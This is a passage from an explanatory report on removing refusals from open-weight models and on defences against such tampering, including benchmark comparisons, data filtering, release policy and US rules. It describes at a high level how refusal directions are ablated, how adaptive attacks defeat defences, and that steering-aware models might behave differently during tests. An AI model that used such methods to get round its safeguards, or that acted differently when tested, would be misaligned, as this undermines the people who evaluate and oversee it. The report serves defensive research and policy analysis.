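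The company also says the edit does not change the model's reasoning or coding ability. That is plausible for many tasks, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found considerable damage to reasoning in several ablated models, so customers would need to test the claim.

According to *Cybersecurity & Protection*, a page on Fame Systems' site, Abliteration is not the first company to sell such access, and other people had already published abliterated versions of GLM-5.3. An earlier provider, Venice.ai, commissioned an altered model from an independent developer and sells access to it alongside mainstream models. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged versions of that model on Hugging Face, so copies of a commercial product were circulating alongside hobbyists' models. Such services may have become more common recently. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, which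 offers models from many providers.

### Reported uses and misuse

Refusals can obstruct legitimate work. NPR reports that altered models can help with cybersecurity research and catching bad actors, and that police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the automated tool, compares AI models to search engines and opposes letting a few large companies decide what is acceptable. Weidmann also warns that power will become entrenched if only the powerful have unrestricted models.

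10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use these models. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and another 16% processed documents. 10a Labs classed 25% of all the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The malicious category covers tools for fraud, malware and hacking, and any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, so it may include some security testing or adult fiction. A language model made these classifications and no person checked them. The applications averaged about seven stars (bookmarks) each, which suggests that many were small personal projects.

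Lin and colleagues looked for services aimed at the public and found that 52 of 188 AI applications in online directories used models without safeguards. One of these, a role-play service, reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid a monthly fee. They also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums, mostly about erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced forum members gave newcomers instructions for building cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots.

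Reports of specific misuse are fewer and harder to assess. NPR describes users on X who said they had generated pornography with abliterated models, and a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended the automated tool to someone planning scam calls. It also cites the Counter Extremism Project's account of a user in a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack in the United States. The claim doesn't establish what kind of model the user had, whether its answers were accurate or whether they went beyond what was already online.

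Nobody can monitor models that run on personal computers, so the small number of such cases does not show that misuse is rare. Investigators may find traces if they seize a computer, but by then they already have a suspect. The growing number of uploads does not show that harm is growing either, since many people may download these models out of curiosity or to avoid needless refusals.

Researchers learn much more when they can observe requests directly. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) monitored image tools that run on Hugging Face. It found that 73% of requests were sexual, and that 83% of those were for undressing or otherwise sexualising a person. These figures don't measure how people use abliterated text models. A hosted text service could in principle provide similar evidence, but one such service, Abliteration, advertises that it retains no data by default.

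## Tests of safeguards against tampering

The developer of an open-weight model has to build any protection into the weights before release. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, most of which make refusal harder to remove. Some train the weights to resist later changes, and others leave dangerous material out of the training data. Several defences work well against particular attacks, but none has yet withstood the full range of tampering in independent tests. Filtering the training data has given the most durable results so far, though it only covers knowledge that a developer can identify and remove.

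Defences tend to look stronger in their inventors' tests than in other people's. According to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), papers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps (small updates to the weights), but outside teams have found that the best defences last only several hundred. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models give no results from tampering tests. They add that it is unclear whether developers can make models resistant enough to meaningfully hinder misuse.

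### Telling a defence from a broken model

A model that refuses everything or writes nonsense gives few harmful answers, so a low harm score doesn't prove that a defence works. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, therefore combined several measures when they compared seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters:

score = (1 − harm) × quality × knowledge kept

Harm is an average over five attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality is the lowest of three figures: the share of answers that are coherent, the share of answers that address the question, and the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. Knowledge kept is the defended model's MMLU score divided by the original model's, capped at 1.

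One defence, which disguises the refusal signal, cut average harm in Qwen2.5-7B from 0.50 to 0.06, the lowest of any defence tested. But the defended model addressed the question in only 53% of its answers and kept 85% of its MMLU score. Multiplying these two figures by one minus the harm score gives a combined score of 0.94 × 0.53 × 0.85 ≈ 0.42, worse than the undefended model's 0.47.

### Training refusal to survive disturbed activations

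Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations while the model learns. An algorithm searches for a small change to the activations that would make the model answer harmfully, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change. In simplified form, training looks for the weights that minimise

the largest value of L(x + δ) over all small disturbances δ,

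where x is the activation and L is a penalty for harmful output.

In the earlier toy example, a model refuses any request with a harmfulness score above 4, so lowering a request's score from 5 to 3.5 makes the model comply. If training raises that request's score to 6, the same 1.5-point reduction leaves it at 4.5 and the model still refuses. But if training also raises a harmless request's score from 3.5 to 4.5, the model now refuses that request too.

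ReFAT removes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) introduced in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, follows the same principle and can be added to other defences.

Circuit breakers interfere with how a model processes harmful text. Training keeps the activations for harmless examples as they were, but pushes those for harmful examples until they are perpendicular to the originals. If a harmful example originally produced the activation (3, 4), a new activation of (4, −3) would meet this objective, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. The aim is to scramble the information the model would need to give a harmful answer. RepBend, another defence, also changes a model's activations through training.

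*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tested published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four of these defences. The table shows how many of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding questions each version answered, and its harmful compliance rate after each of two attacks. The first attack removes a difference-in-means refusal direction. In the second, an automated tool makes 200 attempts at editing the weights, and the table gives the result of the most successful one.

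| Defence | Harmless questions answered | Compliance after removal of the direction | Compliance after automated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 20.8% | 6.8% | 82.3% |
| ReFAT | 60.4% | 4.4% | 85.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 95.6% | 1.1% | 24.0% |
| RepBend | 98.4% | 4.8% | 1.3% |

All four defences stopped most of the harm from the simpler attack. Latent adversarial training and ReFAT did almost nothing against the automated tool, and they made the model refuse many harmless questions. RepBend has the best results in the table, but an attacker who kept adapting to the defence eventually reached compliance rates of 58% against RepBend, 60% against ReFAT and 75% against circuit breakers.

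The same defences worked much less consistently on other models. With circuit breakers, compliance after removal of the direction was 0% in Yi-1.5-9B and 6.5% in GLM-4-9B, but 35% in Mistral-7B, 65% in Gemma-2-9B and 78% in Qwen3-8B. Latent adversarial training achieved 0% in the Yi model only by making it unusable, as it answered just 0.4% of the harmless questions and got the lowest possible mark for conversation. Muhamed and colleagues trained these versions themselves and tried only three to five settings for each, so better tuning might have helped. Even so, a defence's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

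### Spreading or hiding the refusal signal

Ordinary refusals are short and similar, which may partly explain why a single direction can control them. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to give longer refusals. Each refusal opened with a neutral overview of the topic, then declined the request and gave an ethical reason. The training set contained 4,289 harmful requests with such refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with normal answers.

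The table shows how many of 550 harmful questions the models refused after ablation in the weights, and how much the extra training reduced their general knowledge.

| Model | Refusals after ablation, ordinary version | Refusals after ablation, extended version | MMLU before and after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 47.5 → 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.6 → 65.0 |
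| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 60.9 → 59.6 |

Ablation also did more damage to the extended versions. About 11% of the extended Llama model's answers became incoherent, compared with none from the ordinary version. This could deter attackers, but it also means some of the surviving refusals come from a more damaged model. The study did not measure needless refusals, and no outside team seems to have repeated the test.

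Abu Shairah and colleagues believe that longer refusals spread the signal over many dimensions. They point out that ablation reduced the gap between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by 29 units in the ordinary Llama model but only 14 in the extended one. However, the extended model had a smaller gap both before and after ablation (61 against 83 afterwards). It still refused far more often, so the separation between prompts can't be the whole explanation.

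Brugere and colleagues reduce the separation on purpose. Their method, INSEP, makes harmful and harmless prompts look alike along the refusal direction, so that an attacker who compares the two groups gets a poor estimate of that direction. If p is how far an activation extends along it, training reduces

d = (mean p for harmful prompts − mean p for harmless prompts)² / (variance of p for harmful prompts + variance of p for harmless prompts).

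If the means are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, d is 16/2 = 8. Moving the means to 3.2 and 2.8 lowers d to 0.16/2 = 0.08. Other parts of the training objective preserve the model's refusals and its ordinary answers, so the model has to base its refusals on something other than this direction.

Two further methods are meant to mislead the attacker. Muhamed and colleagues alter a few neurons so that they respond to harmful requests with a strong decoy signal, perpendicular to the refusal direction. An attacker who estimates the refusal direction by difference-in-means should then find mainly the decoy. Adding the decoys takes about two minutes on one graphics processor and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the decoys cut compliance from 85.1% to 1.8% when the estimated direction was removed, but compliance was 18% after the automated edits. A version designed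 to resist attackers who adapt to the defence complied in 65% of cases at worst.

In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes, or aliases, and corrects the parts of the model that read them. Truong reports that this raised refusal scores after ablation by 2.16 points in Llama-3-8B and by 14.70 points in Gemma-2-9B, but also damaged general ability more in Gemma-2-9B.

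The comparison by Brugere and colleagues includes most of these methods, along with Booster, a defence against harmful fine-tuning. Higher combined scores are better.

| Defence | Average harm, Qwen2.5-7B | Combined score, Qwen2.5-7B | Mean combined score, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
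| Latent adversarial training | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Booster | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| ReFAT | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Refusal aliases (seven models) | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

INSEP scored much higher than the rival methods, but its inventors ran the test. The prompts used to create the attacks largely overlapped with INSEP's training prompts, although the defence also held when the attacker used a separate set. Brugere and colleagues did not test the defence against fine-tuning or against attackers who tailor their search to the defended model. They also ran the rival methods with default settings. When they searched for better settings on Qwen2.5-7B, the score for circuit breakers rose from 0.46 to 0.76, which closed most of the gap with INSEP.

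In tests by Brugere's team, ReFAT did worse than no defence on five of the eight models, but it almost stopped the simple attack in Muhamed's test. Brugere's team retrained the defence for each model, while Muhamed and colleagues used a published version of one model, so ReFAT's default settings may not transfer well.

### Training the weights to resist later changes

Tampering attack resistance, or TAR, rehearses the attack during training. It simulates several steps of hostile fine-tuning, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the original weights θ to make the simulated attack less successful. It minimises

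(average harm after simulated attacks on θ) + λ × (loss of normal behaviour),

where λ sets how much weight the model's ordinary usefulness gets.

SEAM, another defence, is designed to make hostile fine-tuning ruin the model. A gradient measures how fast the training loss would rise as each weight increases, and fine-tuning moves the weights in the opposite direction. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless examples point in opposing directions.

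A model with two weights might have a loss gradient of (3, 4) on harmful examples and (−4, −3) on harmless ones. A training step toward harmful answers, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes the weights by −0.1 × (3, 4) = (−0.3, −0.4). The loss on harmless examples then rises by about (−0.3) × (−4) + (−0.4) × (−3) = 2.4, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it learns to be harmful.

Both defences are designed to resist attackers who fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues tested them against ablation in the weights, which involves no fine-tuning. The table shows harmful compliance rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after ablation.

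| Test set | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

The rates after the edit are higher than any single edited model would reach, because Kuo and colleagues counted a success if any of 96 edited versions answered the request. Still, SEAM clearly offered little protection. TAR did better, but how much better is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives rates of 68% for AdvBench and 77% for HarmBench for what appears to be the same attack on TAR. Adding ART to the defences reduced the success of the attacks by 10% to 20%.

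Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest independent comparison, although one of them had previously worked on latent adversarial training. They tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, some with harmless intent, and one disturbed the activations while the model ran. The benchmark did not include directional ablation, so it complements the tests above. For each model and attack, the researchers searched for the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1.

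Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences: latent adversarial training, ReFAT, circuit breakers, TAR and CRL (an extension of circuit breakers). TAR gave the clearest improvement, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some from ignoring the required answer format. StrongREJECT also scores the quality of an answer, so a less capable model would probably score lower for harm even if it refused no more often.

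CRL helped against accidental damage. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model defended with CRL had an average harm score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Under malicious attacks, both models averaged 0.85.

The researchers themselves also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks either. Two defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, yet average harm after malicious attacks stayed at 0.70 or more. Results were better against a deliberately weakened attack with few training steps and little harmful data, after which Booster, with tuned settings, lowered Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences they tuned kept any model's harm score below 0.82. Such defences might limit damage from careless fine-tuning, but they wouldn't stop a determined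 attacker.

In trials, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to tamper with as related 8-billion-parameter models. This suggests that greater size doesn't make a model more resistant to tampering.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusal training and unlearning both start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from acquiring it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using the usual objective of predicting the next token. For some of the models, they left material related to biological threats out of the training text.

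A program first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In one version of the filter, a small language model then judged the flagged documents from the final phase of training, so that harmless biology could stay in. The strictest version removed every flagged document from all phases of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

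On WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, always picking the longest option gets 46% of questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models scored at about chance level on it.

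The researchers then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out of their training data. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as resistant as models protected by circuit breakers. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the circuit breakers but left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged.

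The inventors ran these tests themselves, although they used larger attacks than earlier studies did. Hossain and colleagues did not include data filtering in their benchmark. The hostile fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used less than 0.1% as much text as the original training, so the result provides little evidence about attackers with much larger budgets. The models were also far less capable than the best open-weight models of 2026.

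The test closest to steering, an attack on the activations, gave a less clear result. The researchers searched for disturbances that would make the models answer a set of sample questions correctly. This worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test, even against filtered models, but failed when the models could not compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbances encouraged good guessing rather than restoring missing knowledge. Combining filtering with circuit breakers gave more protection against this attack.

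Filtering also did not stop the models from using hazardous information when the prompt contained it, as it might after a web search. Circuit breakers helped with this too, but no combination of defences withstood every attack in the study. However, someone who has already found the right passage can read it directly, so the model may add little.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the models on false biology. They had another model rewrite scientific papers to include errors, subtle in one version and obvious in the other, and added these papers to the training data. This gave no clear advantage over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions, perhaps because even the false papers exposed the models to the subject.

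### Filtering in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced that it had filtered the training data of a much larger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to make the model less useful for cyberattacks. According to the Indian Express article *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

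The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot kept general coding skills but removed material about hacking from the text for a middle stage of training and from the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. The filtered model therefore failed about twice as many tasks. It still outperformed its predecessor, according to The Indian Express, so the filtering did not cancel out the general improvement between the two models.

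Hacking skills may be harder to filter out than knowledge of pathogens. Many of the skills needed to exploit a program are also needed to write and repair one, so a model that learns general coding will pick up many of them. The published scores are for the model as Moonshot released it, so they don't show how much of the lost ability fine-tuning could restore.

Refusals had offered little protection in Kimi K3, an earlier model of the same family. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, tested it with the UK AI Security Institute and found that, even without tampering, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. This gives a developer good reason to change the training data rather than rely on refusals.

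### Models that notice steering

A model that could detect steering might be able to resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tested this idea by fine-tuning seven models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it represented. The training data included vectors for 500 concepts, random vectors, and cases with no vector.

The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of steering vectors for concepts it had not seen in training and named the right concept in 71.2% of trials. The weakest, Llama-3-8B, detected only 43.3%. No model reported a vector when there was none. Detection depended heavily on how the researchers computed the vector. Gemma-2-9B detected most vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those in its training, but almost none that pointed elsewhere, so it had not learned to recognise tampering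 in general.

Noticing the vectors did not help the models resist them. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models toward wrong answers to factual questions, and the fine-tuned versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because strong steering often made the original models produce gibberish, while the fine-tuned ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

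Fine-tuning also raised Qwen2.5-32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% without steering, and under steering the fine-tuned model complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original. Some models also lost general ability. Gemma-2-9B fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school mathematics, though slightly weaker fine-tuning recovered part of the loss and the model could still detect the vectors.

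The researchers trained the models only to report steering, so the experiment doesn't rule out that other training could produce resistance to steering. They suggest that the models don't use the signal behind the report to correct their answers. The finding matters more for safety evaluations that rely on steering, because a model that can detect the steering vector might behave differently during the test.

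### Safer vectors for developers who steer

When developers steer their own hosted models to reduce needless refusals, the vector they use can also weaken necessary ones. Xiong and colleagues built an alternative to their compliance vector, called STEER-BIND, from both harmless and harmful requests. They paired 50 harmless instructions with the openings of helpful answers and 50 harmful requests with refusals, then computed the main direction from the whole set.

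The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column adds the automated jailbreak CoP.

| Version | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Harmful requests answered after jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% | 4% | 73% |
| Ordinary compliance vector | 0% | 36% | 93% |
| STEER-BIND | 1% | 5% | 76% |

STEER-BIND removed nearly all the extra risk from steering, but the model remained highly vulnerable to the jailbreak. The benefit is harder to judge because refusals of harmless requests fell only from 2% to 1%, a difference of one request out of 100. The test covers only one model. The method also relies on the developer choosing the vector, so it offers no protection once someone else has the weights.

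## What the evidence means for releasing weights

A company that hosts its own model can remove a bad steering vector the same day. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently gives up the chance to monitor, repair or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK AI Security Institute.

The safeguards in released weights also have to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. Meta released Llama-2 in July 2023, about a year before Arditi and colleagues published their method of removing refusals, and the method worked on it. Meta could have responded to the new method if it had only hosted the model, but because it had released the weights, it could only hope that people would switch to a later version.

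### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the extra harm it would let people do. Arditi and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to defend publishing their method. They believed the method would not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because fine-tuning could already remove refusals.

This argument compares two ways of altering a model whose weights are already public, so it does not show that releasing the weights was safe. If anything, it suggests that developers should rely very little on refusal training when deciding whether to release a model, since there are two easy ways to undo it.

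In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model by fine-tuning it for less than $200, compared with under $5 for the later method of Arditi and colleagues. This fall in cost has probably made little difference, because few people with a serious plan to cause harm would have given up over the higher price.

The skill required to remove a model's safeguards has fallen much further. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it, according to WXXI News. A laptop that cheap could only handle a small model, however. People who download an already altered model need no special skill.

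Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, 20 of them could fine-tune it, and 600 could download an altered copy. If each person with access is equally likely to cause harm, releasing the altered copy makes the expected harm 30 times as high, even though the 20 experts gain nothing. The real increase is probably smaller, because people who can't fine-tune a model may also be less able to act on its answers.

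Models have also become more capable, which weakens the argument most. Arditi and colleagues themselves warned that the risk of misuse, then relatively low, could soon become significant. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases. Removing refusals helps an attacker much more when the model can do this kind of work.

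Some open-weight models refuse so little that steering has hardly any refusals to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. For these models, nearly all the marginal risk of releasing the weights comes from making the capability available rather than from steering.

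The result also depends on what a release is compared with. A new model that is no better than existing open-weight models adds little risk, because an attacker could use one of those instead. But if ten successive releases each raise the success rate on a dangerous task by 2 percentage points, a regulator who compares each release only with the one before will miss the total increase of 20 points.

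### The capability lag

Comparison with closed models, whose weights are not public, depends partly on how far behind open-weight models are. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures this lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. By this measure, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out. The other 29 days are the time since then, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

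Other estimates of the lag in general ability are somewhat longer. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's. The essay *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a much longer lag on those whose questions are private.

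| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of the best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
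| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The gap between scores on public and private benchmarks may mean that some developers have tuned their models to well-known tests, or that test questions have leaked into the training data. Either would make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

The cybersecurity figures matter more for decisions about misuse. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The network had no active defenders, so this result doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would do against a well-protected company. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model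 for cybersecurity at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag seems to have shortened. AISI treats it as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar abilities without the safeguards. This works for flaws that defenders can find early and repair everywhere, but it helps less in cases like the Firefox attacks, where the attacker needs only the few days between when a fix is published and when it reaches people's computers.

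The lower price of open-weight models partly makes up for their lag. One long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, although it didn't get as far into the network.

Hardware, however, limits who can run the most capable open-weight models. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised processors. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one processor scored 23 points below. Someone working at home is therefore much further behind than the headline figures suggest, unless they rent computers or pay a company to run an altered model.

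### The case for openness

Open weights have made much of the research on these risks possible, because outside researchers need access to a model's internals to study steering, unlearning and tampering. AISI uses open-weight models for some of its safety research.

Open weights also have ordinary practical advantages. A hospital or law firm can run a model on its own computers without sending confidential records to the developer, and nobody else can change or discontinue its copy. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb valued the "full flexibility" to adapt them, and Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Access to US models could cost up to 30 times more per token.

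Competition between hosts helps keep those prices low. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with enough servers can offer an open-weight model, which pushes the price toward the cost of computing. Open-weight models received 60% of American users' requests through the service OpenRouter in August 2026, measured in tokens, and most of those models were Chinese. Uren notes that the figure leaves out companies that run models on their own machines.

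These figures are also relevant to marginal risk. If one American developer withholds its weights, many users will choose a Chinese model instead, so the decision may prevent little misuse. Withholding would prevent more misuse if the model were clearly better than any already public.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated tool for removing refusals, argues more broadly that access to unrestricted models prevents power from becoming concentrated. His concern is reasonable because a company or government that controls a widely used model could restrict legitimate speech as well as dangerous instructions. Removing refusals after release lets users bypass such restrictions.

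Weidmann's argument supports access to unrestricted models in general, but it does not establish that every capability should be public. Someone could accept it for political speech, fiction and security testing and still want to keep detailed knowledge of pathogens out of the weights. Access to the weights also doesn't give everyone equal power when the best models need dozens of expensive processors. A state or a criminal organisation can afford that hardware, but poorer users have to run weaker models.

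### Options for developers and hosts

Removing refusals takes little effort, so a developer should know what its model can do without them before it releases the weights. OpenAI tested this for gpt-oss-120b by fine-tuning a version for harmful purposes and evaluating it on biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version did not reach its "High" capability level. With this kind of test, a developer does not need to know how robust the refusals are, because it assumes that attackers will remove them.

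The test is only useful if the developer tries several methods, since a model can keep its refusals after one edit and lose nearly all of them after another, as Gemma-4-31B did in Young's experiments. The developer also needs to measure how well the altered model performs dangerous tasks, because a rise in compliance may add little risk if the answers are poor. It can then compare the results with those of existing open-weight models whose refusals have been removed in the same way. If an existing model completes 40% of the tasks, the case for withholding a new model that completes 42% is weak, but the case for withholding one that completes 70% is much stronger.

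Staged access gives a developer time to run these tests and fix any problems it finds before releasing the weights. It also gives defenders time to prepare. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 without its weights while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But a delay doesn't stop others from removing a model's refusals once the weights are out. According to SUN MEDIA's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), Z.ai published GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model in August 2026, and the start-up Abliteration was selling a version without refusals by the end of that month.

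The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, proposes making staged release routine. American laboratories would get protection from competition law when they cooperated on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. This would give users a dependable supply of American models, but it would also create pressure to release on time. The plan's safety would therefore depend largely on whether the evaluators could block a release and whether they tested models with the refusals removed.

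Filtering the training data has held up best against tampering so far, and it is the only one of these options that limits the information an altered model contains. Its main drawback is that the removed information often has good uses. A model trained on less text about pathogens, for example, may be less useful to vaccine researchers. A developer could release a filtered model openly and offer the unfiltered version through a hosted service to users whose identity it has checked.

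After a model's release, Hugging Face and similar sites can still restrict versions built specifically for harmful purposes, according to WXXI News, which cites the *International AI Safety Report*. This would make altered models harder to find but wouldn't remove the copies people already have. Weidmann is already working to keep the automated tool available if hosting sites start to remove altered models.

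Companies that run altered models for paying customers may be a better target for regulation than sites that store model files. These companies can check identities, filter requests and keep records, and many of their customers could not run the most capable models themselves. Customers would lose some privacy under such rules, and the rules would not affect small models on home computers, though those models are less capable.

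### Rules in the United States

No federal rule requires a developer to get permission before it publishes weights. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The order also states that it gives no authority to create licences, permits or advance approval for developing or distributing models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

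The order led to a voluntary testing framework, which officials presented to leading companies on 4 August. Developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. The framework does not cover open-weight models, according to three anonymous sources in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities.

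Several other outlets reported the same exclusion, so it is well supported, but no official text confirms it. The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The exclusion may also be temporary. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua's sources expected that an exempt model could face review later if its capabilities jumped.

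Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, explains that the exclusion means one less hurdle for companies that are trying to catch up, but may also push customers toward closed models that appear to have government approval. It also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry officials most, though a voluntary scheme for American developers would not have covered those anyway.

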